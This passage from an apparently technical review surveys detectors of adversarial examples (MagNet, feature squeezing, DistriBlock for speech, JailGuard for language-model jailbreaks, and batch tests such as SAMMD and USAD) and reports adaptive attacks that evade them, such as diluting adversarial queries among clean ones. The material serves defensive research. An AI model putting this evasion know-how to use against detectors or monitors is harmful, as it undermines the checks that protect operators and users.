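| BIM, L∞, ε = 0.01 | 28.6% | 96.0% |
| BIM, L∞, ε = 0.025 | 11.1% | 99.9% |
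| BIM, L2, ε = 0.25 | 18.4% | 76.3% |
| BIM, L2, ε = 0.5 | 6.6% | 83.3% |
| DeepFool, L∞ | 4.5% | 93.4% |
| Carlini and Wagner, L2 | 0.0% | 93.7% |
| Carlini and Wagner, L∞ | 0.0% | 83.0% |
| Carlini and Wagner, L0 | 0.0% | 77.5% |

These figures cover the whole system, including the repair step, so they don't measure how many examples the divergence detectors caught. They also include images on which the attack had failed, which were nearly half of the images for the weaker FGSM attack.

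BIM was easier to stop when its perturbation was larger, whereas larger perturbations often make uncertainty scores less effective. Meng's tests at different confidence settings suggest why. The reformer usually restored the correct label at low confidence and failed more often at high confidence, where the detectors caught more of the examples. At intermediate settings, both the reformer and the detectors were weaker and overall accuracy dipped, though it stayed above 80% at every setting from 0 to 100.

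On clean images, MagNet lowered accuracy from 90.6% to 86.8%. The three detectors together should reject at most about 2.5% of clean images, so part of the drop probably comes from classifying the autoencoder's copies instead of the originals.

The MNIST results do not test JSD, because Meng found that two reconstruction-error detectors and the reformer were enough and left out the divergence detectors. Accuracy on adversarial digits was above 99% for nine of the ten attacks and 92.0% for Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack.

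Meng also tested an attacker who knew about the reformer. This experiment used no detectors and eight autoencoders, trained with a penalty for resembling one another. Carlini and Wagner's attack targeted a classifier behind one autoencoder. Accuracy was at most 0.1% when MagNet used that same autoencoder and above 90% when it used any other. Picking one of the eight at random gave about 81%, roughly as expected if the attack succeeds fully in one case out of eight and mostly fails in the rest. Meng did not test an attack on all eight at once, or any attack that also tried to lower the JSD. Later researchers attacked the complete system.

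### Feature squeezing

An autoencoder takes training, and it is itself a network that someone could attack. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, replaced it with simple, fixed image operations. Their detector classifies the original image and a simplified, or "squeezed", copy, and uses the L1 distance between the two predictions as its score. They tried three kinds of squeezer:

- Bit-depth reduction rounds each colour value to fewer levels. For i bits, it multiplies a value between 0 and 1 by 2^i − 1, rounds the result to a whole number and divides it by 2^i − 1 again. With one bit, every grey pixel becomes black or white.
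- Median smoothing replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours, for example in a window of 2 by 2 pixels.
- Non-local means searches a larger area for patches that look alike and averages them, which cancels out some of the noise.

Xu and colleagues first measured how well a classifier labels the squeezed images. For each dataset, they attacked 100 images that the network had classified correctly. The CIFAR-10 network was a DenseNet, a deep image classifier. The last column gives its accuracy on clean test images.

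| Squeezer | FGSM | BIM | Carlini and Wagner, L2 | Carlini and Wagner, L0 | Clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 8% | 0% | 0% | 94.8% |
| 4-bit colour | 21% | 29% | 84% | 7% | 93.1% |
| 2×2 median | 38% | 56% | 87% | 88% | 89.3% |
| Non-local means | 27% | 46% | 84% | 11% | 91.2% |

Each squeezer undoes only some attacks. The L0 attack makes large changes to about 2% of the pixels. Rounding leaves these changes in place, but a median filter removes isolated extreme values.

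FGSM was the hardest attack to undo. It shifts every pixel by about 0.016, while the levels in 4-bit colour are 0.067 apart. Rounding cancels the shift in about three quarters of the pixels but moves the rest to the next level, making their shift four times as large. The average shift therefore stays about the same, which may help the attack survive.

Carlini and Wagner's L2 examples show why comparing two predictions is useful. The network's average confidence was 97.9% on these adversarial images and 92.2% on clean test images, so a threshold on low confidence would have missed most of them. But rounding the colours restored the correct label for 84% of the adversarial images, which means the predictions before and after rounding differed.

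Median smoothing causes more false alarms. It lowers accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images by 5.5 percentage points, so it must change the predicted label of at least 5.5% of them. A detector that uses median smoothing and has a 5% false-positive rate must accept some clean images whose predicted label changed, and it will also accept adversarial images with similar scores.

Because the squeezers have different weaknesses, Xu and colleagues combined several in a joint detector. Across eleven attacks, it detected 98% of the adversarial examples on MNIST and 85% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with false-positive rates of around 5%. A follow-up note, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017), reports detection accuracies of 98.8% on MNIST and 87.5% on CIFAR-10 for Carlini and Wagner's attacks alone.

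Unlike MagNet's figures, these rates do not include a repair step. The attacker in these tests did not know about the squeezing, and Xu and colleagues say that adaptive attacks need further study. They also warn against relying on a squeezed image alone. An attacker who knows that the defender rounds pixels to black or white can set every pixel to 0.49 or 0.51. The image looks uniformly grey to a person, but rounding turns it into any black-and-white picture the attacker wants. Xu and colleagues expect that comparing the two predictions would easily catch this, since the grey image and the rounded picture look nothing alike.

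### A second model trained on fewer images

The two predictions can also come from two models that see the same input. Liu, Chen and Chen (2018), in *Less is More*, trained one network on all the training images and another on a reduced set without the hardest ones. They argue that unusual training images extend the decision boundary so far that adversarial examples fall inside it. The second network should therefore respond differently from the first to an attack but classify most clean images the same way.

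They chose which images to remove in two ways. For handwritten digits, they trained a classifier on 340 computer fonts, enlarged to 71,400 images by rotating and scaling the characters. They discarded every MNIST digit for which this classifier gave the correct class a probability below 0.9999, which left 30,618 of the 60,000 training images. Where no standard examples like fonts exist, they trained the network on the full set and discarded the images on which it was least confident.

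The score is the KL divergence of the original network's prediction from the reduced network's. On MNIST, Liu and colleagues set the threshold to accept 98% of clean digits, which put it at only 0.0068. If the original network is 99.9% sure of a digit and the reduced network 99.0% sure, the KL divergence is already 0.0067. Such a low threshold works only on data where both networks are almost certain of nearly every clean image.

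They made the adversarial examples against the reduced network, using BIM and Carlini and Wagner's attack.

| Attack on MNIST | Setting | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| BIM | 5 steps | 33.8% |
| BIM | 10 steps | 85.5% |
| BIM | 15 steps | 96.3% |
| Carlini and Wagner | confidence 0 | 99.3% |
| Carlini and Wagner | confidence 0.5 | 100.0% |
| Carlini and Wagner | confidence 5 | 95.6% |

The detector missed two thirds of the BIM examples with five steps, but the reduced network classified 99.8% of those correctly, so the combined system detected or correctly classified 99.9% of the attacks. With 15 steps the detector missed few examples, and the reduced network classified only 1.7% of those correctly. The range of 94.67% to 99.89% in the paper's abstract mixes two measures, because its upper end is for the combined system.

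On the SVHN house-number dataset, the detector caught 94.7% of adversarial examples made with Carlini and Wagner's attack while wrongly flagging 6% of clean images. Removing more training images improved detection until the reduced network had too little data and overfitted.

The main risk for this detector is that adversarial examples, especially high-confidence ones, often transfer between networks. An example that fools both networks in the same way produces a small KL divergence, so the detector can miss it. Liu and colleagues tested confidence settings only up to 5, whereas Meng went up to 40 on MNIST. Liu and colleagues also left for future work whether an attacker who knows the method could evade it.

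### Entropy under a sliding mask

*Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* (2025) uses many altered copies of an image instead of one. A dark square moves across the image from left to right and top to bottom, and the network classifies the image at each position. In the paper's example, the prediction hardly changed as the square covered parts of a clean image but became unstable for an adversarial one.

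The score is the average entropy over the n mask positions, where p_ij is the probability of class j with the mask at position i:

$$H_{\mathrm{SMCE}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl(-\sum_{j} p_{ij}\log_2 p_{ij}\Bigr)$$

This score is the expected entropy, the part that mutual information subtracts from the total. It is high when the individual predictions are uncertain, whether or not they agree, so it does not measure how much confidence and labels fluctuate under the mask, as the paper says it does. Suppose the network is 99% sure of "dog" at half of the mask positions and 99% sure of "cat" at the other half. Each prediction has an entropy of 0.08 bits, so the average is also 0.08. This is below the paper's default threshold of 0.1, so the detector accepts the image even though the label depends on where the mask is. The JSD of the same predictions would be 0.92 bits, close to the maximum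 for two classes.

The experiments used CIFAR-10, and the main results are for a ResNet-18 with 96% accuracy. The table shows results for a 7-by-7-pixel mask. The false-positive rates follow from the published precision and recall. APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

| Attack | Adversarial images detected | Clean images flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 97% | 5% | 96.0% |
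| DeepFool | 95% | 15% | 90.0% |
| FGSM | 93% | 22% | 85.5% |
| PGD | 75% | 23% | 76.0% |
| APGD | 82% | 32% | 75.0% |
| BIM | 81% | 56% | 62.5% |

Half of the test images were adversarial, so guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. The highest accuracy in the paper is 96.5%, for JSMA with a smaller mask. BIM, PGD and APGD were the hardest of these six attacks to detect, and the paper reports that their entropies were distributed much like those of clean images. These three attacks also evade detection based on the entropy of a single prediction, because their repeated steps move the image far past the decision boundary. Covering a small part of such an image may not be enough to move it back across.

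Even these figures are optimistic, because the experimenters tried several thresholds for each attack and reported the best result. A defender has to choose one threshold without knowing the attack. The detector also needs an accurate classifier. With a ResNet-18 that was only 80.8% accurate, the detector's accuracy across ten attacks ranged from 52% to 78%, since a weaker network is less certain about clean images too.

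The paper compares its detector's score of 76% against PGD attacks to about 47% for adversarial training. But the 76% is the share of images that the detector correctly identified as clean or adversarial, whereas an adversarially trained model has to find the correct label of each attacked image. The paper did not test an attacker who knew about the mask.

### Successive steps in speech recognition

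A speech recogniser produces a sequence of output distributions for each recording, one per time step. Each distribution gives probabilities for the tokens in the recogniser's vocabulary, which may be letters, parts of words or written characters. A defender can therefore compare predictions within a single run, without altering the input or training a second model.

*DistriBlock* (Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer, 2023) detects adversarial audio using the JSD and the KL divergence between a speech recogniser's output distributions at steps t and t + 1. These distributions should change gradually, because the recogniser cuts the audio into short overlapping frames, so neighbouring steps share some of the same sound, and it often predicts the same token several times in a row. An adversarial perturbation forces the recogniser towards a transcript that does not match the sound, which may cause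 larger jumps between steps.

DistriBlock also computes four quantities at each step: the entropy and the median, minimum and maximum token probability. It summarises each of the six quantities over the recording by its mean, median, minimum or maximum, which gives 24 possible scores. The simplest detector fits a normal distribution to one score on clean recordings and flags a new recording if its score is improbably low or high under that distribution.

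Pizarro and colleagues tested seven recognisers for English, German, Italian and Mandarin. Two used wav2vec 2.0, a pretrained speech network. Three used LSTMs, an older type of network for sequences, and two used transformers. For each attack, they compared 100 clean recordings of up to five seconds with 100 adversarial ones.

Two of the attacks were targeted, meaning they made the system output a sentence the attacker chose. One was an audio version of Carlini and Wagner's attack, and the other, the psychoacoustic attack, also hides the noise below the threshold of human hearing. The other three only had to cause transcription errors. They were PGD, a genetic algorithm that needs no gradients, and Kenansville, which removes weak frequencies from the recording.

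The table gives the AUC, averaged over the seven systems, for the mean over time of the median token probability and for a small neural network that uses all the measurements. Pizarro and colleagues trained this network on 80 clean recordings and 80 of Carlini and Wagner's adversarial examples.

| Attack | Mean of the median probability | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 0.989 | 0.989 |
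| Psychoacoustic | 0.990 | 0.988 |
| PGD | 0.866 | 0.796 |
| Genetic | 0.597 | 0.694 |
| Kenansville | 0.898 | 0.919 |

The simple detector's AUC against Carlini and Wagner's attack was still 0.970 when the clean recordings contained background noise. Against untargeted attacks, the detector had to flag 49% of clean recordings on average to catch at least half of the adversarial examples, a serious practical problem that the AUCs do not show. Pizarro and colleagues consider these attacks less threatening because the attacker does not control the transcript and people can easily hear the noise.

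The comparison between steps contributed little to these results. On a validation set with Carlini and Wagner's attack, the 24 scores ranked as follows:

| Score | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Mean of the median probability | 0.987 |
| Mean entropy | 0.987 |
| Mean KL divergence between steps | 0.916 |
| Largest JSD between steps | 0.848 |
| Mean JSD between steps | 0.672 |

Plain uncertainty worked better than either divergence. The AUC of the mean JSD also varied greatly between systems. It was 0.98 for the English LSTM recogniser with an added language model, 0.93 for the same type of recogniser without one, and 0.49 for the Italian one. One possible reason is that the LSTM and transformer systems produce the transcript one token at a time. Neighbouring tokens usually differ in clean speech too, so the JSD between steps is high even without an attack. Pizarro and colleagues do not know why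 the median probability works so well. It may be another measure of uncertainty, because in a vocabulary of thousands of tokens it rises when the system spreads some probability over tokens that normally get almost none.

### DistriBlock's own adaptive test

Pizarro and colleagues then attacked their detector using full knowledge of how it worked. They started from finished adversarial recordings and ran another 1,000 steps of gradient descent with a penalty for any difference between the recording's score and the average score of clean speech. The new examples still produced the attacker's sentence almost every time. The simple detector's accuracy fell to 45% on average, slightly worse than guessing.

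The adaptive attack's examples were much noisier. Their ratio of speech to added noise was between −12 and 4 decibels, compared with 15 to 32 for the ordinary attack, depending on the system. A negative value means the noise has more energy than the speech. Pizarro and colleagues used this difference to build a second defence, which again compares two predictions. They transcribed each recording before and after filtering out noise and high frequencies, and counted how many words changed. This raised accuracy to 92% on the examples that had fooled the simple detector.

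From this they conclude that an adaptive attack either fails to evade DistriBlock or adds enough noise for the filter to detect it. Some results in their appendix do not fit this conclusion. In one variant, the attack targeted both the mean of the median probability and the mean KL divergence between steps. For the Mandarin wav2vec system, the speech-to-noise ratio hardly changed (from 22.2 to 21.9 decibels), but the AUC was only 0.52, compared with 0.99 for the ordinary attack. For the German wav2vec system and the Mandarin transformer, the AUC was 0.44 and 0.53, and the ratio fell by only 3 to 4 decibels. For the other four systems, the AUC was between 0.76 and 0.87. The published filter results are for the noisy examples, and the attacks did not try to evade the filter.

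### Comparing a language model's responses

A language model also outputs a distribution over tokens at each step, but comparing neighbouring steps makes little sense because successive words in ordinary text are supposed to differ. JailGuard, a detector from 2023, instead compares whole responses to find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to fulfil a request it would normally refuse. It makes several altered copies of a prompt, collects the model's response to each, and flags the prompt if the responses diverge too much. The idea is that an attack depends more on its exact wording than an ordinary question does, so the model may comply with some copies and refuse others.

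Text responses are harder to compare than image predictions because they are not sets of probabilities, so the detector needs a way to measure how similar two texts are in meaning. An ordinary request, such as one for a short story, can also produce very different responses, which may cause false alarms. If a jailbreak works on every altered copy, the responses agree and the detector has no divergence to measure.

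## Statistical tests on batches of inputs

Dropout uncertainty and the other scores described so far are computed for one input at a time. *One Stone, Two Birds* (2025) argues that a detector that works this way generally cannot be perfect, because perfect detection requires a gap between clean and adversarial inputs, and attacks leave none. A defender can instead collect a batch of inputs and test whether it comes from the clean distribution. Differences too weak to flag any single input can then add up to strong evidence, but the result applies only to the batch as a whole.

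### The two-sample test

The defender keeps a reference set X of n clean inputs and collects a batch Y of m queries, which are the inputs that users send to the model. The null hypothesis is that X and Y come from the same distribution. A test statistic T(X, Y) measures how much the two sets differ. If it is too large, the test rejects the null hypothesis and flags the batch. A permutation test determines what counts as too large:

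1. Compute T for the actual reference set and batch.
2. Pool all n + m inputs, shuffle them, and split them again into sets of n and m.
3. Compute T for the shuffled sets, and repeat this R times with new shuffles.
4. Flag the batch if at most a share α of the R + 1 values, including the actual one, are as large as the actual one.

If the batch is clean, the labels "reference" and "query" are interchangeable. The actual value is equally likely to have any rank among the R + 1 values, so the probability of a false alarm is at most α. *USAD*, the 2026 detection method, uses 100 shuffles and α = 0.05. It flags a batch only if at most four shuffled values equal or exceed the actual one, which happens for at most 5 in 101 clean batches.

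This guarantee holds for any statistic and any batch size, and the defender needs no knowledge of the attack. But it requires clean queries to be independent and come from the same distribution as the reference set. It applies per batch, so a service that tests 1,000 clean batches a day can expect up to about 50 false alarms.

The power of the test is the probability that it flags a batch containing adversarial examples. High power is not guaranteed, and small sets limit it. Suppose the reference values are 1, 2 and 3, the queries are 7, 8 and 9, and T is the absolute difference between the two means. There are 20 ways to split the six numbers into two sets of three, and two of them (10%) give a difference as large as the observed one. The test therefore cannot reject at α = 0.05, however far apart the two groups are. With four numbers in each set, the share falls to 2 in 70, or about 3%,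 which is low enough to reject.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

For images, most of these tests use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) as the statistic. It starts from a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel:

$$k(x,y) = \exp\Bigl(-\frac{\|x-y\|^2}{b^2}\Bigr)$$

The kernel is 1 for identical inputs and approaches 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth b sets how quickly it falls. Writing P for the clean distribution and Q for the distribution of the queries, the squared MMD is

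$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q) = E[k(x,x')] + E[k(y,y')] - 2\,E[k(x,y)]$$

where x and x′ are independent draws from P, and y and y′ are independent draws from Q. In words, it is the average similarity between two clean inputs, plus the average similarity between two queries, minus twice the average similarity between a clean input and a query. If these averages are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, the squared MMD is 0.3. If P and Q are the same, all three averages are equal and the MMD is zero.

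With a Gaussian kernel, the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so in principle it can detect any difference. In practice, the defender estimates it from finite sets, and random variation in the estimate can hide a small difference. The bandwidth b also matters, because all pairs of different images have a similarity near 0 if b is far too small and near 1 if it is far too large.

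### Batches of digits, apps and blood samples

*On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues, 2017) applied an MMD test directly to the inputs, with a Gaussian kernel and 10,000 resamplings to set the threshold. The paper used MNIST digits and two non-image datasets. DREBIN describes Android apps, some of them malware, and MicroRNA contains measurements of blood serum from breast cancer patients and a control group.

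Besides FGSM and JSMA, they used attacks designed for two simpler classifiers: a linear support vector machine (SVM), which separates classes with a flat boundary, and a decision tree, which classifies an input through a sequence of conditions on its features. They counted an attack as confidently detected if all 200 runs of the test at a given batch size rejected the null hypothesis. The table gives the smallest such batch size for each attack.

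| Data | FGSM | JSMA | SVM attack | Decision-tree attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 50 | 100 | 10 | not detected with 500 |
| DREBIN | 50 | 50 | 10 | 50 |
| MicroRNA | 50 | 10 | not tested | 50 |

Clean batches passed about 95% of the time, as they should at α = 0.05.

The attack on the MNIST decision tree changed only one pixel on average. For sets of 1,000 digits, the MMD between attacked digits and the original data was 0.100, compared with 0.105 between unaltered training and test digits. For FGSM with ε = 0.275, it was 0.603. An MMD on raw pixels depends on how much an attack alters the pixels, so it can miss a one-pixel change that is enough to change a decision tree's prediction.

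This failure also weakens Grosse and colleagues' general argument that adversarial examples must follow a different distribution from the training data, because otherwise the classifier would get them right. Even if the distributions do differ, the difference may be too small to detect in a batch of practical size.

Testing each class separately reduced the batch size needed in several cases. For JSMA on MNIST, it fell from 100 to 50. However, the paper's text and its table of results are inconsistent about whether to group inputs by their original class or by the class the model wrongly predicts. In the table, the reduction for JSMA on MNIST occurs only with the original class, which a defender would not know.

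### From pixels to the classifier's features

Carlini and Wagner (2017) found that the MMD test usually accepted adversarial CIFAR-10 images as clean. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, repeated the experiment with six attacks and got the same result. They attributed this to how earlier researchers had used the test and proposed a version with three changes, called SAMMD (semantic-aware MMD).

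One change is to the kernel. Two photographs of cats may differ greatly in their pixels, so a Gaussian kernel on pixels is a poor measure of similarity. SAMMD also compares the classifier's features, meaning the values in its second-to-last layer:

$$k(x,y) = \bigl[(1-w)\,s(x,y) + w\bigr]\,q(x,y)$$

Here s is a Gaussian kernel on the features, q is a Gaussian kernel on the images, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. The factor q ensures that the MMD is still zero only when the two distributions are identical. Gao and colleagues found that adversarial and clean images differed much more in the later layers of a ResNet-18 than in the early ones.

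Another change is to tune w and the two bandwidths for power. For reasonably large sets, power depends mainly on the ratio

$$J = \frac{\mathrm{MMD}^2}{\sigma}$$

where σ measures how much the estimated MMD varies from one adversarial batch to another. SAMMD uses part of the reference set and part of the batch to find the kernel with the highest estimated J, then runs the test on the rest. Without this split, the tuning could pick up chance differences and the test would mistake them for evidence.

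SAMMD's last change accounts for dependence between inputs, which can arise when an attacker makes several adversarial examples from one image. When inputs are related, an ordinary permutation test can reject too often, even if both sets come from the same source. SAMMD replaces shuffling with a wild bootstrap, which multiplies the terms of the statistic by random weights. Neighbouring inputs get similar weights, so the simulated values keep some of the dependence. The change also matters for false alarms, because clean queries can be related, for example as successive frames from one camera.

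SAMMD had the highest power of the tests compared for each of the six attacks, with batches of 500 images and an L∞ budget of 8/255. It also worked when the features came from a different network than the one under attack.

Gao and colleagues also ran their own adaptive test. Because SAMMD tunes its kernel on each new batch, they argue that an attacker can only target a version with fixed settings. They used PGD to raise the classifier's loss while lowering J for that version. The resulting images did not evade SAMMD, and only 61% of them fooled the classifier, compared with 100% for ordinary PGD. An attacker who optimised against many possible kernels might do better.

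### Spread and local instability in USAD

Batches of 500 are impractical if the defender has to react quickly. *USAD* reports that the power of an MMD test on features falls from 91% with 100 adversarial examples to 78% with 50 and 59% with 20. Its explanation is that MMD mainly detects a shift in the centre of the distribution and is insensitive to differences in uncertainty.

"Uncertainty" here means the variation in the classifier's features, not the entropy of its output probabilities, which the method never uses. A Gaussian-kernel maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) does rise when only the spread of the features changes. But in the paper's comparison, the MMD values of clean and adversarial batches largely overlapped, even though the features of the adversarial batches were much more spread out.

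USAD therefore replaces MMD on the features with two other statistics. Variance discrepancy (VD) compares how widely the features are spread in the two sets. For a distribution P, with f(x) for the features of x and a Gaussian kernel ℓ, the spread is

$$V_P = E[\ell(f(x),f(x))] - E[\ell(f(x),f(x'))]$$

The first term is always 1, because it compares each input with itself. The spread is therefore 1 minus the average similarity between two different inputs. VD is the squared difference between the spreads of the two sets:

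$$\mathrm{VD} = (V_P - V_Q)^2$$

If pairs of clean images have an average similarity of 0.7 and pairs of queries 0.4, the spreads are 0.3 and 0.6, and VD is 0.09. An unusually tightly clustered batch also raises VD, but moving all of a batch's features in the same direction does not, because the distances between them stay the same.

Perturbation-based covariance discrepancy (PCD) measures how the features of each single input respond to noise:

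1. Make 200 copies of the input, each with different Gaussian noise of about one brightness step.
2. Compute the features of every copy.
3. Compute their covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together.
4. Do this for every input in the reference set and the batch, then calculate the squared MMD between the two sets of matrices.

The idea is that adversarial examples lie close to a decision boundary, where small changes affect the features more.

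In a synthetic test with a two-dimensional classifier, widening the spread of the queries raised VD from 0.004 to 0.218 and left PCD at zero. Moving the queries towards the decision boundary raised PCD from 0 to 1.64, while VD stayed at about 0.003. Like the uncertainty scores in earlier sections, PCD therefore depends partly on how close to the boundary an attack stops.

To combine the two, the defender repeatedly draws pairs of clean batches and calculates the covariance matrix Σ of VD and PCD across them. The combined statistic is

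$$T = \begin{pmatrix}\mathrm{VD} & \mathrm{PCD}\end{pmatrix}\,\Sigma^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}\mathrm{VD}\\ \mathrm{PCD}\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying by the inverse of Σ scales each of the two statistics by its usual variation on clean data and reduces double counting when they rise together. A permutation test on T then sets the threshold.

### Small batches and small perturbations

The table shows each test's power against PGD on CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18, an L∞ budget of 4/255 and batches containing only adversarial examples. MMD-DUAL is a recent test that combines several kernels.

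| Batch size | SAMMD | MMD-DUAL | PCD | VD | USAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

USAD's power is close to 1 even with ten queries, but VD alone achieves the same power. VD is also faster, taking 0.016 seconds per test on CIFAR-10 compared with 0.132 for USAD.

Smaller perturbations are harder to detect. The next table gives USAD's power for batches of 50 adversarial examples made against a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

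| Attack | CIFAR-10, 1/255 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | ImageNet, 1/255 | ImageNet, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| BIM | 0.22 | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| FGSM | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| PGD | 0.66 | 0.93 | 0.22 | 0.81 |

At 4/255, USAD's power was at least 0.97 for every attack on both datasets. These values depend on the experimental set-up. In further experiments in the same paper, the power against PGD at 2/255 on CIFAR-10 was about 0.77 instead of 0.93.

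Kopetzki and colleagues found the opposite trend for Dirichlet-based models. Unlike their scores, USAD may benefit from a larger budget because a larger budget moves the features further from their usual pattern. However, the iterative attacks in these experiments took only five steps, so they may not have pushed images as far past the boundary as longer attacks would.

### Batches that are mostly clean

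An attacker can hide adversarial examples among ordinary queries. The table shows how often each test flagged batches of 50 inputs as the share of adversarial examples fell, again for PGD at 4/255 on CIFAR-10.

| Adversarial share | SAMMD | PCD | VD | USAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 60% | 0.34 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 40% | 0.20 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 20% | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
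| 0% | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

At a share of 20%, VD alone had more than twice the power of the combined test, since PCD contributed mostly noise.

Larger batches improve detection only up to a limit set by the size of the reference set. The differences that VD and PCD measure shrink roughly in proportion to the adversarial share, so halving the share requires about four times as much data for the same power. Here the amount of data means the effective sample size, nm/(n + m), where n and m are the sizes of the reference set and the batch. With 100 reference images, it is 33 for a batch of 50 and 91 for a batch of 1,000, and it can never exceed 100. A defender who expects rare attacks therefore needs a larger reference set as well as larger batches.

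In an experiment with 100 reference images and PGD at 8/255, USAD flagged 65% of batches of 50 and 96% of batches of 1,000 when 10% of the images were adversarial. When 5% were adversarial, it flagged 15% and 40%, respectively. With only ten adversarial images in a batch of 1,000, it flagged 7% of batches, hardly more than its false-alarm rate. An attacker who needs only a few successes can therefore evade the test by mixing adversarial queries with enough clean ones.

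### The designers' own adaptive attacks

The paper that introduced USAD also reports an attack on it. PGD had full access to the classifier and the detector, and tried to raise the classification loss while lowering the statistic for the whole batch. With a budget of 4/255 and ten queries, VD's power fell from 1.00 to 0.19 and PCD's from 0.49 to 0.39. USAD's power was 0.82 under the same attack, and rose to nearly 1 with 20 queries. PCD's extra computation is worthwhile here, because the attack controlled the overall spread more easily than the response to noise.

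USAD did less well in a second test, reported in an appendix. Its designers adapted Carlini and Wagner's attack to target USAD and ran it for 200 steps per image. USAD flagged only 44.8% of batches of 50 images. PFD, a recent detector for single inputs, caught none of the images under a corresponding attack.

USAD's drop may be partly due to the small perturbations, whose L2 size averaged only 0.072. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 1/255 gives an L2 size of 0.217, and USAD was already weak against ordinary attacks with that budget. The paper does not report how often USAD detects ordinary attacks with an average L2 size of 0.072, so the effect of the evasion itself remains unclear.

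### Harmless shifts and the search for the faulty input

A rejection is evidence that the batch differs from the reference set, which can happen without any attack. When Grosse and colleagues mirrored MNIST digits, the MMD rose to 0.306, slightly more than under FGSM with ε = 0.07 (0.281). *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) uses an MMD test on batches of queries to a language model to find users who are trying to copy the model. The MMD value alone therefore cannot show what caused the difference.

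VD and PCD respond to fewer kinds of change, but they are not specific to attacks either. The USAD experiments included CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of clean images similar to CIFAR-10. PCD flagged 7.8% of these batches and VD 9.8%, although α was 5%. When the thresholds were raised so that each test flagged only 1% of these batches, the tests still detected more than 99% of the PGD batches. But CIFAR-10.1 is a mild shift, the PGD batches were entirely adversarial, and a defender needs examples of the expected harmless shifts to set thresholds this way. A change in the mix of classes could also cause false alarms. If most users send pictures of cats, the features will probably be less spread out than in a reference set with ten classes, and VD will rise.

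The test also does not identify which inputs in a flagged batch are adversarial. *USAD* suggests that the defender respond by slowing down traffic from the source, running a more compute-intensive detector on each input or asking a person to look at the batch. It also shows how to calculate how much each query contributes to VD and PCD, so that the defender can examine the largest contributors first. The false-alarm guarantee does not cover this ranking.

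## Whether adversarial inputs lie where a model is uncertain

Detection by uncertainty rests on a chain of four assumptions:

1. Adversarial inputs lie off the data manifold, the thin region of input space that natural inputs occupy.
2. A good model is uncertain there.
3. The score that the defender computes captures this uncertainty.
4. Clean inputs rarely get equally high scores.

A detector misses attacks if adversarial inputs stay on the data manifold, if the model is confident away from it, or if its score doesn't reflect the model's real uncertainty. It raises false alarms if clean inputs also get high scores.

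### Three places where an adversarial input can lie

Feinman and colleagues argue that moving an image along the manifold can change what it shows, for example from one digit to another. An adversarial perturbation doesn't change what a person sees, so they infer that it must push the image off the manifold. This argument has a gap, because an image can also move along the manifold without changing class, as when a digit becomes thicker or more slanted.

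They then distinguish three positions for an input off the manifold, each of which affects their two scores differently. The scores are the density of the predicted class's training data around the input and the disagreement between dropout runs.

| Position of the adversarial input | Density | Dropout disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Far from the wrong class's data | Low, so suspicious | Depends on the distance to the decision boundary |
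| In a "pocket": close to the wrong class's data, far from the boundary | Looks normal | Looks normal |
| Close to both classes' data and to the boundary | Looks normal | High, so suspicious |

Together, the two scores can detect adversarial inputs in two of these positions, but neither detects an input in a pocket. Training examples of the predicted class surround such an input, and small changes to the model do not move the boundary across it.

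Where an adversarial input lies depends partly on how long the attack runs. Feinman and colleagues followed several MNIST digits through the steps of BIM. The density for the correct class fell and the density for the wrong class rose, and the two usually crossed at about the step where the label changed, so further steps bring the input closer to a pocket. But on CIFAR-10, the inputs from long BIM attacks that evaded detection by dropout uncertainty still had low density, which suggests that they were far from both the boundary and the wrong class's data.

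The density score also depends on a bandwidth, which sets how far each training example's influence extends. If the bandwidth is too small, the estimate has gaps between training examples, and a clean input in a gap looks isolated. If it is too large, the estimate smooths over real gaps.

### How far adversarial examples are from the manifold

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, measured how far adversarial examples lie from the data manifold, using data whose manifold is known. They generated pictures of the letters A to J from 1,000 computer fonts, varying each letter's position, size, slant and rotation. They attacked a classifier with PGD, stopping when the predicted label changed, and then searched for the picture closest to each adversarial example that the generator could produce with the same letter and font.

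The closest image on the manifold was almost always the original, so the distance to the manifold was about the size of the perturbation. This means the attack had moved the image off the manifold almost at right angles. On EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, the researchers approximated the manifold around each image from its 50 nearest neighbours and got the same result.

This is good evidence that ordinary attacks move inputs off the manifold, but a small perturbation can't move them far, because an adversarial example's distance from the manifold is at most the size of the perturbation. A detector based on uncertainty would work only if the model's uncertainty rose steeply over that short distance.

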